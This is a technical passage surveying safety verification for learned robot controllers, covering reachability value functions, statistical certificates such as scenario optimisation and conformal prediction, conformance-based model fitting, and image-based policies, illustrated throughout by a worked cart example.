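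If the value function is Lipschitz, one simulated run can verify nearby starts as well. For the sampled cart without a disturbance and with γ = 0.99, the simulated run from 1.2 has a discounted score of −0.19. The margins l and g change by at most 1 per metre, and the theorem gives V the same bound, so every start within 0.19 metres of 1.2 also succeeds. With γ = 0.9, the same run scores only −0.019 and verifies only the starts within 1.9 centimetres. Training error does not affect this check, because the check uses only a simulated run and a proven Lipschitz constant.

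Li and colleagues developed two checks that also cover disturbances, one using the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and the other using second-order cone programming, a form of convex optimisation. Either can certify a neighbourhood of the robot's current state in real time, or a larger region in advance. They applied the framework to a race between two small drones, with 12 state variables in total. The learned policy had to stay out of the other drone's airflow while overtaking it and flying through a gate. The other drone's acceleration was uncertain by up to 0.1 m/s². The policy overtook safely in hardware experiments.

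Other work has tried to discount without changing which states count as successful. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier methods for altering the meaning of the value function and proposes a backup that preserves the function's zero boundary. For a fixed policy, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that discounting a reward for the first safe arrival leaves the set of successful states unchanged.

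### Learning from camera images

All of these methods need margin functions, but some failures are hard to write as a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) study a robot arm that must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They first train a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how the robot's actions change that state. A second network learns from labelled images which latent states are failures, and its output replaces g. They then learn a value function for avoiding failures, with no goal to reach, by applying the discounted avoid backup to runs that the world model generates.

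They first tested the approach on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, for which they could compute the true unsafe set on a grid. The image-based value function wrongly classified 0.3 percent of states as safe, compared with 1.1 percent for a network that saw the true state, but it rejected more safe states. Its policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states from which it could be avoided, compared with 246 for the other network.

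In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Nakamura and colleagues used the value function as a filter that replaces the arm's action with a safer one when the predicted value comes too close to failure. Over 50 trials, the filter raised the share of safe lifts from 64 to 80 percent, and a block fell in the other 20 percent. With a competing filter, 68 percent of lifts were safe at one setting, and at a stricter setting the arm left the task unfinished in 70 percent of trials.

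Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on 1,300 recorded runs with a real bag of sweets, then filtered a policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 percent, but sweets still spilled in 26.4 percent of runs, usually less than 5 percent of the bag. These are good results for a task whose physics is so hard to model by hand. But the value function averages over the world model's predictions instead of taking the worst case, and Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only relative to the training data. In an experiment with a car, when they left right turns out of the training data, the value function classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could keep the car safe.

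### Navigating in unknown surroundings

A mobile robot that discovers obstacles as it moves needs a new value function for each new view. Derajić trains networks in advance to turn the current observation into a safety function quickly enough for real-time control. Either a planner uses this function to judge the safety of the point where its short planned path ends, or a filter uses it to correct unsafe control inputs. In simulations and hardware tests on ground and flying robots, these methods avoided collisions better than purely geometric ones, especially when obstacles moved or the planner planned only a short way ahead.

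Derajić also builds a lower bound on V into the network. For an avoid problem, V is never lower than the current margin g, because the worst moment of a run is at least as bad as the first. The network therefore learns only a non-negative correction to add to g. This means the learned safe set can't overlap an obstacle that the robot has detected, however large the network's error is.

This leaves the states that are outside every obstacle but from which a collision is unavoidable. For example, g is negative when the heavier cart is at 0.3 metres and moving right too fast to brake, so if the learned correction is too small, the cart still counts as safe. For several moving obstacles, Derajić combines functions learned for one obstacle at a time. DeepReach's three-vehicle test showed that analysing vehicles in pairs can miss states from which a robot could avoid either of two vehicles but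 not both.

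## Whether a statistical guarantee is enough

A learned value function can be wrong about which states are good, so someone has to check it before a robot relies on it. The usual check is statistical. You draw starting states at random, simulate the policy from each, and use the results to bound how often it fails. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as verification.

One side reserves the word "verification" for sound methods. Manganaris and colleagues describe formal verification as proving that a program meets its specification. They place falsification, which searches for a run that violates the specification, among the validation methods that give weaker guarantees. By this standard, measuring a low failure rate in random runs counts as testing, no matter how many runs there are.

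The other side replies that a proof about a small, idealised model may be weak evidence about the robot you deploy. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and finds that formal methods can give strong guarantees, but only if the criteria, state estimates and assumptions about the dynamics represent the task accurately. Ganai and colleagues add that preparing for the worst possible disturbance can be too conservative, and consider random disturbances a more reasonable setting.

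### Counting runs without a failure

Suppose a policy fails with probability p on a random run. The probability that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. If p is at least ε, this is at most (1 − ε)^N, and we can choose N to make that smaller than some tiny β:

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10^(−6), this gives 1,375 runs. If all of them succeed, the failure probability is below 1 percent with confidence 1 − β, where β is the chance that a policy with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would pass the test. Reducing β to 10^(−12) only doubles the number of runs, to 2,750, while reducing ε to 0.001 at the original β increases it about tenfold, to 13,809.

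The formula doesn't include the number of state variables, so the cart and a pair of drones with 12 state variables both need 1,375 runs. But covering the drones' initial set with the crude sensitivity bound would take 11^12 boxes. The formula also doesn't use the equations of motion or the network's weights, so the runs can come from a black-box simulator or a real robot.

But a random run is only defined once the tester has chosen a distribution for the starts and the disturbances. For example, a cart that starts at −1.65 just misses the goal under a steady push of −0.1. If the test instead draws a new push between −0.1 and 0.1 every tenth of a second, the cart misses only if nearly all 20 pushes are close to −0.1, which has a probability below one in 10^15. No feasible number of runs would reveal this failure. The resulting guarantee may be enough if the real disturbance is turbulence,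 but it is useless if the disturbance is a steady crosswind.

### Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction

The zero-failure bound answers a yes-or-no question that we fixed in advance. Scenario optimisation also lets us choose something on the basis of the samples. For example, we may want the smallest number z that the cart's final position rarely exceeds. We simulate N random runs and take the largest final position as z. In general, the method replaces the requirement "the constraint fails with probability at most ε" with N sampled constraints, and finds the best solution that satisfies them all. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use a standard sample size for convex problems:

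N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

where d counts the quantities we choose, whatever the number of state variables. For the cart's z, d is 1 and the formula gives 2,964 runs. This is more than necessary, because with a single quantity the earlier 1,375 are enough.

Conformal prediction gives similar guarantees by ranking errors. As Wan and colleagues explain, you run a predictor on cases whose outcomes you know, record its errors, and use a quantile of those errors as the margin for later predictions. This works because the error on a new case from the same distribution is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 recorded errors, the next error has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest.

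That 95 percent is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a margin that is too small. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, give a bound with a separate confidence level. If k of N random runs from a candidate set fail, then with confidence 1 − β at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe, provided that

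Σ_(i=0)^k C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. For k = 0 the sum has one term, (1 − ε)^N, which is the zero-failure bound. If the tester allows one failure, the cart needs 1,661 runs instead of 1,375. Lin and Bansal derive the inequality from both theories and prove that split conformal prediction, which keeps calibration cases separate from training cases, reduces to scenario optimisation.

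Both methods require later cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If some situations are up to c times as likely in use as in calibration, the bound on the failure probability rises from ε to cε. Suppose we calibrate with the cart's starts spread evenly over [0.8, 1.2], but in use they are spread evenly over only the top quarter of that range. Then c is 4, and a 1 percent bound becomes 4 percent. If an opponent can always choose the same bad start, c has no limit and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

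### Certifying a learned value function

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use sampling to correct a value function from DeepReach. They keep the network but change the threshold that separates good states from bad ones. The procedure below takes negative values to mean success.

1. Set the threshold so high that every state counts as good.
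2. Draw N states at random from those that count as good, and simulate the learned policy from each.
3. If any run fails, lower the threshold to the lowest learned value among the failures, which removes all of them. Then repeat step 2 with new states.
4. Stop when a whole batch succeeds.

We can try this on the faulty network from the previous section, whose set of good starts for the cart began at −1.73 instead of −1.578. If each simulation uses the worst push, the threshold settles near −0.02. This moves the left edge back to −1.578, but it also moves the right edge from 1.5, which was correct, to 1.43. The same shift applies to the whole state space, so correcting an error in one place also removes good states elsewhere.

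Lin and Bansal set ε = 0.001 and β = 10^(−16), which required 75,683 runs per batch, and the procedure usually stopped after three or four batches. They tested it on a car with three state variables and a deliberately undertrained network. The corrected unsafe set contained the true one, and only about 3 in a million further runs failed. The network's errors were concentrated around one heading, and correcting ten groups of states separately increased the certified volume by 35 percent. For three cars avoiding each other, with nine state variables, the correction removed 26 percent of the learned safe set. About 5 in a million further runs failed, both in this test and in a rocket landing with six state variables.

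A single stray failure can remove a large part of the set, so the 2023 method accepts some failures. In the three-car problem, lowering the guarantee from 99.999 to 99.974 percent raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81, but the weaker guarantee permits 26 times as many unsafe states.

Lin and Bansal also retrained the networks on simulated outcomes, giving overoptimistic errors 1,000 times the weight of pessimistic ones. The table shows the volumes they could certify at 99.99 percent.

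| Problem | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding collisions | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

Only the last problem is a reach-avoid task, and they could certify nothing from the original network. This fits the trouble DeepReach had with satellite docking, where the goal was also close to an obstacle.

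Neither method covers worst-case disturbances, which Lin and Bansal leave to future work in both papers. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the same kind of threshold correction and describes the guarantee as a bound on the probability that a state in the accepted set is unsafe.

### Certificates computed in flight

Smith and colleagues use sampling in the control loop of a simulated race between two drones. A learned policy flies the drone while it is in a certified region. If the drone is outside the region found by a coarse global check, the software samples a ball of states at the edge of that region and shrinks the ball until a new batch of samples contains no failures. If the drone is outside this ball too, a conventional planner steers it towards the nearest certified region. Across 500 random starts, the combined controller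 succeeded more often than the other controllers they tried.

They allowed a failure probability of up to 10 percent because a stricter limit would have needed more samples than the drone could process in time. They also point out that this figure applies to states drawn from their sampling distribution, not to the states a drone visits in flight.

The handover between controllers may make that difference worse. Suppose a certified set for the cart, [−1.578, 1.5), is wrong only in its leftmost 3 centimetres, which make up 1 percent of it. Random samples rarely land there, but a recovery controller that brings the cart in from −2 and hands over at the edge will hand over inside those 3 centimetres every time. A learned set is also most likely to be wrong at its edge.

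Repeated testing is a smaller problem. The procedure draws batches until one is clean, so a bad set has several chances to pass. Smith and colleagues treat only the last batch as verification and leave a guarantee for the whole process to future work. A simple bound seems to apply, because a bad set passes any one batch with probability at most β and therefore passes at least one of m batches with probability at most mβ. The increase hardly matters at β = 10^(−16), but at the β of 0.001 that Smith and colleagues use, ten batches would raise the chance to as much as 1 percent.

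### Sampling the reachable set

Sampling can also approximate the forward reachable set. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone (2020) randomly sample initial states, disturbances and uncertain parameters, simulate each combination, and take the convex hull of the resulting states at each time. They prove that this hull converges to the convex hull of the true reachable set as the number of samples grows. With finitely many samples, the hull can leave out reachable states, so it can't prove that the robot avoids unsafe states. If the true set is convex, the hull always lies inside it.

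The gap can be large. For the cart with a new random push every tenth of a second, the highest of 1,000 runs typically ends near 0.19, while the true upper end is 0.249. Lew and Pavone therefore adjust the samples by gradient ascent, changing each start and disturbance to move the run further from the centre of the set. For the cart, one large step can reach the true ends, because a higher start or a stronger push always moves the final position to the right. They used the method to plan a route for a spacecraft with 13 state variables in 875 milliseconds, but said they could not guarantee its safety for every possible mass and inertia.

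Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, obtain a guarantee for a finite number of samples M by padding the hull with a margin r. This needs a Lipschitz constant L for the map from a run's inputs to its final state. Cover the boundary of the input set with n balls of radius r/(2L), and let q be the lowest probability that one sample lands in any given ball. The probability that some ball gets no sample is at most

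n(1 − q)^M.

If every ball contains a sampled input, each boundary input is within r/L of a sampled input, so its result is within r of a sampled result. The padded hull then contains the whole reachable set, provided that every point on the boundary of the reachable set is the result of an input on the boundary of the input set.

For the cart without disturbance, the boundary of X₀ is the two points 0.8 and 1.2, and L is 0.135 at two seconds. With a margin of 1 centimetre, 150 runs are enough for a confidence of 1 − 10^(−6).

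This result is stronger than the zero-failure bound because the padded hull, if correct, contains every run, including those an adversary would choose. Only the algorithm's choice of samples is random, so the guarantee still holds if the starts in use follow a different distribution. But the method needs a proven Lipschitz constant, and the number of samples now depends on the dimension. Six independent carts would need tens of millions of runs for the same margin and confidence, because few samples land near any given corner of a six-dimensional box.

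### Confidence from measured data

All these methods take the simulator as given. In *Data-Driven Verification under Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, Salamati, Soudjani and Zamani (2020) instead use measurements of a system whose equations are partly unknown. They ask how confident we can be that the system satisfies an STL formula with at least a required probability. The probability accounts for random noise in the system's motion, and the confidence accounts for noise in the measurements.

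Suppose that the cart obeys x' = −kx plus random noise, with k unknown, and that it completes its task with 99 percent probability whenever k is above 0.8. Measurements turn our initial beliefs about k into a posterior distribution. If the posterior is roughly normal, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, we can be about 97.7 percent confident that k is above 0.8, and therefore that the cart has a 99 percent chance of completing its task. More measurements would narrow the distribution.

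Unlike 1 − β, this confidence is a probability about this particular cart given the data, and it depends on what we believed before collecting the data. It also assumes that the true cart has the form x' = −kx for some k. Salamati and colleagues provide algorithms only for linear systems. The earlier *Data-driven and Model-based Verification* (Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate, 2015) combines Bayesian inference with reachability analysis in a similar way, and its case study is also linear.

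If the noise distribution is known, a more specialised sampler can estimate the probability of failures so rare that ordinary simulation would almost never produce them. *Elliptical Slice Sampling for Probabilistic Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2022) does this for STL formulas and reach-avoid tasks when the robot's dynamics are linear or linearisable and the noise is built from Gaussian distributions.

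### Adversaries and retraining

The strongest argument against statistical certificates is that failures may not stay rare. A 1 percent failure set matters little if the robot enters it only by chance, once in a hundred runs, and the failures are minor. But an opponent who can influence the robot will look for that 1 percent. Hsu and colleagues' search for winning defences in the attacker-defender game shows how much such an opponent can find even after a simulation has succeeded.

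Training can exploit a certificate in much the same way, even if no one intends it. Suppose a team tests each policy with 299 runs, which is enough for ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05. If they train 20 policies that each fail 1 percent of the time, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one passes, and they will deploy one that does. Reusing the same test runs is worse, because training can then fit the policy to those starts, and the runs no longer provide independent evidence. The team can avoid both problems by drawing a new batch of runs after the last change to the policy and using it only once. This is harder to do if the robot keeps learning after deployment.

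Unlike a statistical guarantee, a sound enclosure covers every initial state and disturbance in the model, and it stays valid even if someone trained the policy to pass the check.

### Simulated runs have a model too

Any error in the model carries over to a sound proof, which is the best argument for measuring the real system. This argument supports statistical certificates only when their runs come from the real system. Lin and Bansal sampled from simulators in both papers, as did Smith and colleagues. If the simulator's friction is wrong, a million simulated successes are no better than a proof with the same error, and they miss the rare cases that a proof would cover.

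Testing on hardware avoids this but limits the number of runs. For the cart, 1,375 runs of two seconds take 46 minutes, plus the time to reset it. Landing a rocket 75,683 times would be impractical. Wan and colleagues also note that the physical time needed to test real robots limits large-scale sampling. In practice, the choice is often between a proof and a statistical bound that both depend on a model, but the statistical bound can use a simulator too detailed for any set-propagation tool to handle.

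### Evidence that could settle it

For a robot that repeats the same job without an opponent, the best evidence is how often certified policies fail in use. Suppose a delivery robot has a certificate for a failure rate below 0.1 percent. If it fails 20 times in 5,000 trips, the certificate is almost certainly wrong for that job, because the chance of that many failures at the certified rate is less than one in a million. If it completes about 3,000 trips without a failure, those trips alone support a failure rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, as long as conditions stay the same. A statistical guarantee can be enough for such a robot if the owner can tolerate the failures it permits.

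If someone may try to make the robot fail, the relevant evidence comes from a determined search for failures inside the certified set. Wan and colleagues list such a search among the ways to validate a verifier. The searcher should have the same control over starts, wind and other vehicles as a real opponent would. A statistical certificate allows for some failures, so what matters is how quickly the search finds them. If the certificate is a sound proof, a failure in the verified model would mean the verifier has a bug, and a failure on the real robot would usually mean the model is wrong. Smith and colleagues still list hardware validation as future work, so their drone race can't yet provide either kind of evidence about a real robot.

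## What must be known about the robot and its surroundings

Every guarantee described so far holds for a model of the robot and its surroundings, including the statistical ones that rest on simulated runs. The methods differ in how much of that model someone has to supply.

| Method | The robot's motion | The policy | Disturbances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set propagation | equations | the network's weights | bounds | proof |
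| Sensitivity analysis, derived bound | accurate simulator, plus a derivative, Lipschitz or contraction bound | runs in the simulator, and usually the weights | bounds | proof |
| Sensitivity analysis, sampled bound | simulator | runs in the simulator | a way to sample them | statistical guarantee |
| Hamilton-Jacobi, grid | equations | its output at each grid point | bounds | proof, apart from grid error |
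| Hamilton-Jacobi, reinforcement learning | simulator or recorded steps | trained with the value function | a way to sample or simulate them | candidate that needs checking |

A set-propagation tool needs the robot's equations of motion as formulas because it has to bound them over whole sets of states. It also needs the policy network's weights because it bounds the policy's output by working through the network neuron by neuron. It therefore cannot analyze a controller that the manufacturer supplies only as a compiled program.

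Sensitivity analysis can use a simulator to run a policy without access to the policy's internals. But a proof also requires a known limit on the simulator's numerical error and a bound on how far trajectories spread apart, which usually comes from the system's equations and the policy's weights. DryVR estimates this bound from samples, without the equations or weights, but the result is not a proof.

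A grid solver needs the robot's equations of motion to compute the Hamiltonian, but it only has to query the policy at the grid points. A fixed policy can therefore be a black box, as long as its output changes continuously. This no longer works when the policy acts on an imperfect state estimate. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the equations, but it doesn't prove that the policy satisfies the property.

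The three methods that give proofs all need a bound on the disturbance. Nobody knows this bound in advance for wind, wear or physics missing from the model, so it has to be found by measurement.

### Widening the disturbance until the data fit

The usual approach is to keep the model's equations and enlarge its uncertainty. A model is reachset conformant if every measurement of the real robot lies inside the model's reachable set for the same initial state, control inputs and time. In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (2021), Liu, Schürmann and Althoff look for the model with the smallest reachable sets that still contain all the recorded data.

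Let D be the unknown limit on the disturbance to the cart. Without a disturbance, a cart that starts at 1.0 ends at 0.135 after two seconds. A disturbance of up to D can shift that endpoint by at most (1 − e^(−2))D, or 0.865D. Suppose a recorded two-second run from 1.0 ends at 0.28. The model fits this run only if 0.865D is at least 0.145, so D has to be at least 0.167 instead of 0.1.

This wider limit has to apply to all of X₀ = [0.8, 1.2], where the final reachable set is

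[0.108 − 0.865D, 0.162 + 0.865D].

"Reach" requires the upper end to be at most 0.3, which gives D ≤ 0.159. For larger D, the property fails in the model because a cart that starts at 1.2 under a steady push of D is still outside the goal at the deadline. "Avoid" holds within the two seconds if D is below about 1.547.

| Limit on \|d\| | Final set | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.022, 0.249] | holds | holds |
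| 0.159 | [−0.029, 0.300] | just holds | holds |
| 0.2 | [−0.065, 0.335] | fails | holds |
| 1.0 | [−0.756, 1.027] | fails | holds |
| 1.6 | [−1.275, 1.546] | fails | fails |

Including the recorded run makes "reach" impossible to prove, even though that run ended inside the goal. The proof should fail, because a cart that started at 1.2 and received the same pushes would end at 0.307, just outside the goal. "Avoid" tolerates almost ten times as much disturbance because the policy moves the cart away from B.

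The required enlargement can also show what is missing from a model. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, a 2026 paper on screening control problems before reinforcement learning, a quadrotor model left out the ground effect, the change in lift close to the ground. The effect appeared in the fitted disturbance set almost entirely as a disturbance to vertical velocity, which is where it acts.

### Fitting nonlinear models

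*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) extends this approach to nonlinear models. The user supplies the equations and the shapes of the uncertainty sets. For each recorded run, the method simulates the model without uncertainty and linearises the equations along that simulation. A linear program then scales the uncertainty sets to keep the reachable sets small while containing every measurement. Finally, the method enlarges the uncertainty sets further to compensate for the linearisation error, so that the nonlinear model can also produce the recorded data.

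Containing the recorded runs doesn't guarantee that the model will contain the next one. If n recorded runs determine d scaling factors, the model covers a new run with an average probability of at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

Lützow and colleagues also give a bound with a separate confidence level. For a pendulum with five scaling factors, 500 recorded runs guarantee, with confidence above 1 − 10^(−6), that a new run has at least a 95 percent chance of fitting the model. For the cart, which has only one factor, D, the bound reduces to the zero-failure formula. Whether a run that fits the model also completes the task depends on what has been proved about the model.

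Lützow and colleagues tested the method on recorded data from a KUKA industrial arm with six joints. Each test case was a window of five samples, a tenth of a second apart. Models fitted to 200 windows covered about 98 percent of new windows. Like other guarantees based on sampled data, the method's guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, for example if the arm starts carrying a heavier load.

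### Which proofs carry over

Reachset conformance compares the robot with the model at each time separately. This is enough to transfer a proof from the model to the robot if the proof shows that the reachable set misses B, or that it lies wholly inside A at one moment, but not if the proof follows individual runs.

The earlier clause requires the cart to stay above 0.35 for the first second or to drop below 0.2 by time 2. Suppose a real cart starts at 1.0, is at 0.31 after one second and then falls slowly to 0.22 at time 2. Both measurements lie inside the model's reachable sets for |d| ≤ 0.1, which are [0.305, 0.431] at time 1 and [0.049, 0.222] at time 2. But no single run of the model passes through both, because from 0.31 it would reach 0.177 or lower a second later. The cart therefore violates the clause even though every run of the model satisfies it.

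Trace conformance rules this out by requiring the model to reproduce each measured sequence as a whole. According to Lützow and colleagues, it transfers linear temporal logic properties of the measured outputs, including obligations with "or". Simulation conformance is stricter and also requires the model to reproduce the internal states, so someone has to measure them.

In tests on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, the models fitted for reachset conformance reproduced none of the new sequences, while the trace-conformant models reproduced 97 to 98 percent. For the quadrotor, the trace-conformant models' reachable sets were only about 1 percent larger. Trace conformance therefore seems the better default for anything beyond a plain "avoid" or a simple "reach".

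### Reachable sets from data

If no equations are available, the analysis can find all the models of a given form that are consistent with measurements, then compute a reachable set that covers all of them.

Suppose we know that the sampled cart follows x_next = ax + w with |w| ≤ 0.01, but we don't know a. We see it move from 1.0 to 0.905 in one step, so a must lie between 0.895 and 0.915. If a is 0.915, a cart that starts at 1.2 could be at 0.301 after 20 steps, just outside the goal. We then see the cart move from 1.2 to 1.072, which lowers the upper limit on a to about 0.902. The highest possible position after 20 steps is now 0.240, which is inside the goal, so we have proved "reach" from two measurements.

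This assumes that the cart is linear and that |w| never exceeds 0.01, neither of which the measurements established. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*, a 2026 paper with a test on a one-tenth-scale car-like robot, also estimates the disturbance set from data. It uses 261 recorded steps from three runs, because an estimate from a single run was too optimistic and did not generalise.

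The equations can also be a neural network trained on recorded motion. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, use one for tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block, whose physics is hard to write down. Their tool computes sound reachable sets for the learned model, and they used it to plan pushes on a real robot. But their planning problem allows only for a bounded error in the current state and treats the learned model as exact. If the model is wrong about how the block slides, the error can grow during the planned motion, and the initial bound may not cover it. Replanning from a new measurement limits this error, but the original set is still not guaranteed to contain every state the real block could reach.

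### Working back from the goal without equations

PARC, short for Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation, is designed for a robot that is already near its goal but has to pass through a narrow gap to get there. Chung, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Reaching Trajectory Design Near Danger with Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation*, begin with a simple planning model that divides the state space into polyhedral regions. In each region the next state is x_next = Cx + c. If the goal is the set of states with Hx ≤ h, then the states that reach it in one step satisfy

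HCx ≤ h − Hc.

Each step back through a region gives another polytope, with no approximation error. Repeating the step over all regions soon produces thousands of polytopes, so PARC follows only the sequence of regions that one example plan passes through. For a small wheeled robot, five steps back through all regions gave 8,836 polytopes, while PARC kept one. PARC then removes every plan that might hit an obstacle, including between time steps. The example plan only has to reach the goal and may itself hit an obstacle.

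A real robot doesn't follow its plan exactly. PARC treats wind, estimation error and imperfect control as one tracking error, which it estimates by sampling.

*Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability* (Chung, Jung and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to black-box robots. The extension, NeuralPARC, uses recordings of the robot performing many versions of a manoeuvre to train a ReLU network that predicts the robot's path from settings such as the initial heading. The robot's controller is part of the black box, so it can be any policy. A ReLU network is piecewise affine, so the same backward step applies, and an algorithm works through the network's regions without an example plan. To allow for the network's errors, NeuralPARC shrinks the goal and enlarges the obstacles by the largest error found in a set of sampled runs. NeuralPARC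 parked a model car by drifting it into a gap, and it guided a boat controlled by a reinforcement-learning policy under large disturbances.

The guarantee assumes that no later error will exceed the largest sampled one. For the cart, suppose the network learns the undisturbed motion perfectly and predicts a final position of 0.135x₀. With a new random push every tenth of a second, the largest error in 1,000 runs is typically about 0.04, but a steady push of 0.1 produces an error of 0.086. Using 0.04 would make every start down to about −1.92 look good, when the true limit is −1.578. Using 0.086 gives the true limit. The backward computation is exact in both cases, so the reliability of the guarantee depends on how thoroughly the testers searched for bad disturbances.

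### Policies that act on images

Writing the closed loop as x' = f(x, π(x), d) assumes that the policy's input is a known function of the state. This assumption fails for a policy that acts on camera images, because no formula gives the image that a robot will see at position x. The image also depends on lighting, dirt on the lens and whatever else is in view.

One remedy is to train a generative network g that produces an image from the state x and a few extra numbers z, which stand for everything else that affects the image. The control input is then π(g(x, z)). The combined network is an ordinary neural network with z as an additional bounded disturbance, so a set-propagation tool or grid solver can handle it in principle. The proof covers only images that g can produce, so it gives no assurance about a wet floor with reflections if g cannot produce one. Latent world models also replace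 the physics with a learned network, which adds a second model that could be wrong.

Another remedy is to leave the images out of the analysis and bound the error in the position or other quantities that the policy extracts from them, much as a value function can allow for a bounded estimation error. The bound can hold only in a trusted domain, which is the region near the data used to measure the error.

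Suppose we test the cart's camera every 5 centimetres from −0.5 to 1.3 and find errors of at most 0.02 metres. Every position in between is within 2.5 centimetres of a test point, so if the error changes by at most 0.8 metres per metre travelled, it can grow by at most another 0.02 metres. The error is then at most 0.04 metres throughout the trusted domain. The policy has a slope of −1, so this error acts like an extra push of up to 0.04 and raises D from 0.1 to 0.14, below the threshold of 0.159. With D = 0.14, every run stays between about −0.013 and 1.2, inside the trusted domain, so the error bound always applies and the proof is complete.

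The weakest part of this argument is the limit of 0.8 on how fast the error changes. For a real camera, this limit usually has to be estimated from samples, and a single reflection could make the error change faster than that between two test points. The tests also cover only the lighting present at the time.

### Contact, friction and people

Contact makes a robot switch between equations of motion. If part of a reachable set has touched a wall and the rest has not, a set-propagation tool has to follow each part separately, and either may split again at the next contact. Simulation-based methods face the same branching. Althoff and colleagues point out that the tree of cases can grow rapidly, and that set propagation can detect branches it has already covered more easily than simulation can. A rigid impact also makes the velocity jump, which violates the continuity conditions that the standard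 Hamilton-Jacobi equation requires.

The place or moment at which a robot switches between modes is also uncertain. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, therefore model uncertainty in both the motion within each mode and the transitions between modes, and fit the model to recorded behaviour. They use linear equations in each mode to keep the model simple. In tests with two robots, each with three degrees of freedom, the approach captured the observed variation and substantially reduced the amount of testing needed.

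Friction makes verification harder even when contacts don't change. Dry friction of strength 0.06 opposes the cart's approach like an extra push of 0.06, which raises D to 0.16, and the proof of "reach" fails. Friction also reverses direction when the velocity changes sign. The KUKA model of Lützow and colleagues smooths this reversal into a steep curve, but the curve bends so sharply near zero velocity that their error bounds diverged for some of the fitted models.

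A robot's model may have no equation of motion for a person, but it can use a limit on how fast the person moves. Althoff and colleagues describe how to compute everywhere that other people or vehicles could be at each moment and treat that region as a forbidden set that changes over time. Suppose someone stands at 3 metres on the cart's rail and can walk towards the cart at up to 1.5 metres per second. The forbidden region at time t is then x ≥ 3 − 1.5t. Every run is inside the goal by about 1.70 seconds, and the cart's reachable set stays clear of the forbidden region until about 1.81 seconds. The cart therefore satisfies "avoid B until A", but it can't satisfy "reach A and never enter B" over the full two seconds.

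With a longer horizon, the forbidden region would cover the whole rail. No policy can guarantee that the robot stays clear of someone who is free to walk into it, so the specification has to change, for example to require only that the robot has stopped before any contact. Assuming that people behave reasonably makes the forbidden region smaller, but the proof then depends on that assumption.

### Is the bottleneck the algorithm or the model?

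If proofs fail mostly because the computed sets are too loose, better algorithms will fix them, but if the main problem is that nobody has a trustworthy model, tighter sets won't help because they may not describe the real robot. Manganaris and colleagues expect progress to come from giving up some of the strength of current guarantees in exchange for scale, weaker assumptions about the environment and more complex models. They argue that full certainty about future events is almost never achievable in unstructured surroundings.

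Hardware measurements could separate the two explanations by showing how the spread of recorded runs compares with the model's true reachable set and the set the tool computed, for the same starts and control inputs. When the true set can't be computed exactly, an extensive search in simulation can approximate it from inside. If recorded runs leave the computed set, the model is wrong, provided that the tool is sound. If they stay well inside and the computed set is much larger than the true one, the algorithm is the problem. If the true set is itself far larger than the spread of the runs, the disturbance bound may be too large or the tests too mild.

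On the cart, the method that discards the dependence between state and input never computes an upper bound below 0.55, although the true set ends at 0.249. The algorithm alone causes this gap. If a hardware run from 1.2 ended at 0.31, the model would be wrong, and no change of algorithm could fix that.

In the test with the small car, the computed sets contained 96.4, 98.2 and 98.2 percent of the measurements from a separate run, for targets of 90, 95 and 99 percent. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* counts this as meeting the guarantee, although 98.2 percent is below the 99 percent target. The shortfall may be due to chance. A result of 98.2 percent would fit one miss in about 55 samples, and if the samples were independent, a method with true coverage of 99 percent would miss at least one of 55 about 40 percent of the time.

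Liu and colleagues recount older tests on real robot arms in which engineers assumed limits on the measurement error and looked for parameters consistent with all the data. Often no such parameters existed, and the engineers had to raise the limits by hand. A proof based on the original limits would have relied on a model that contradicted the measurements.

None of these examples shows a robot violating a reach-avoid property that had been proved for it, but they suggest that whether the model or the algorithm is the harder part depends on the task. For an arm moving freely under constant conditions, a few fitted bounds can cover nearly all of its behaviour over half a second, and the algorithm must then propagate those bounds through a longer task. For tasks involving contact, cameras or people, the model looks like the harder part because the bounds themselves are in doubt.

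## What the computation costs and how large a policy can be verified

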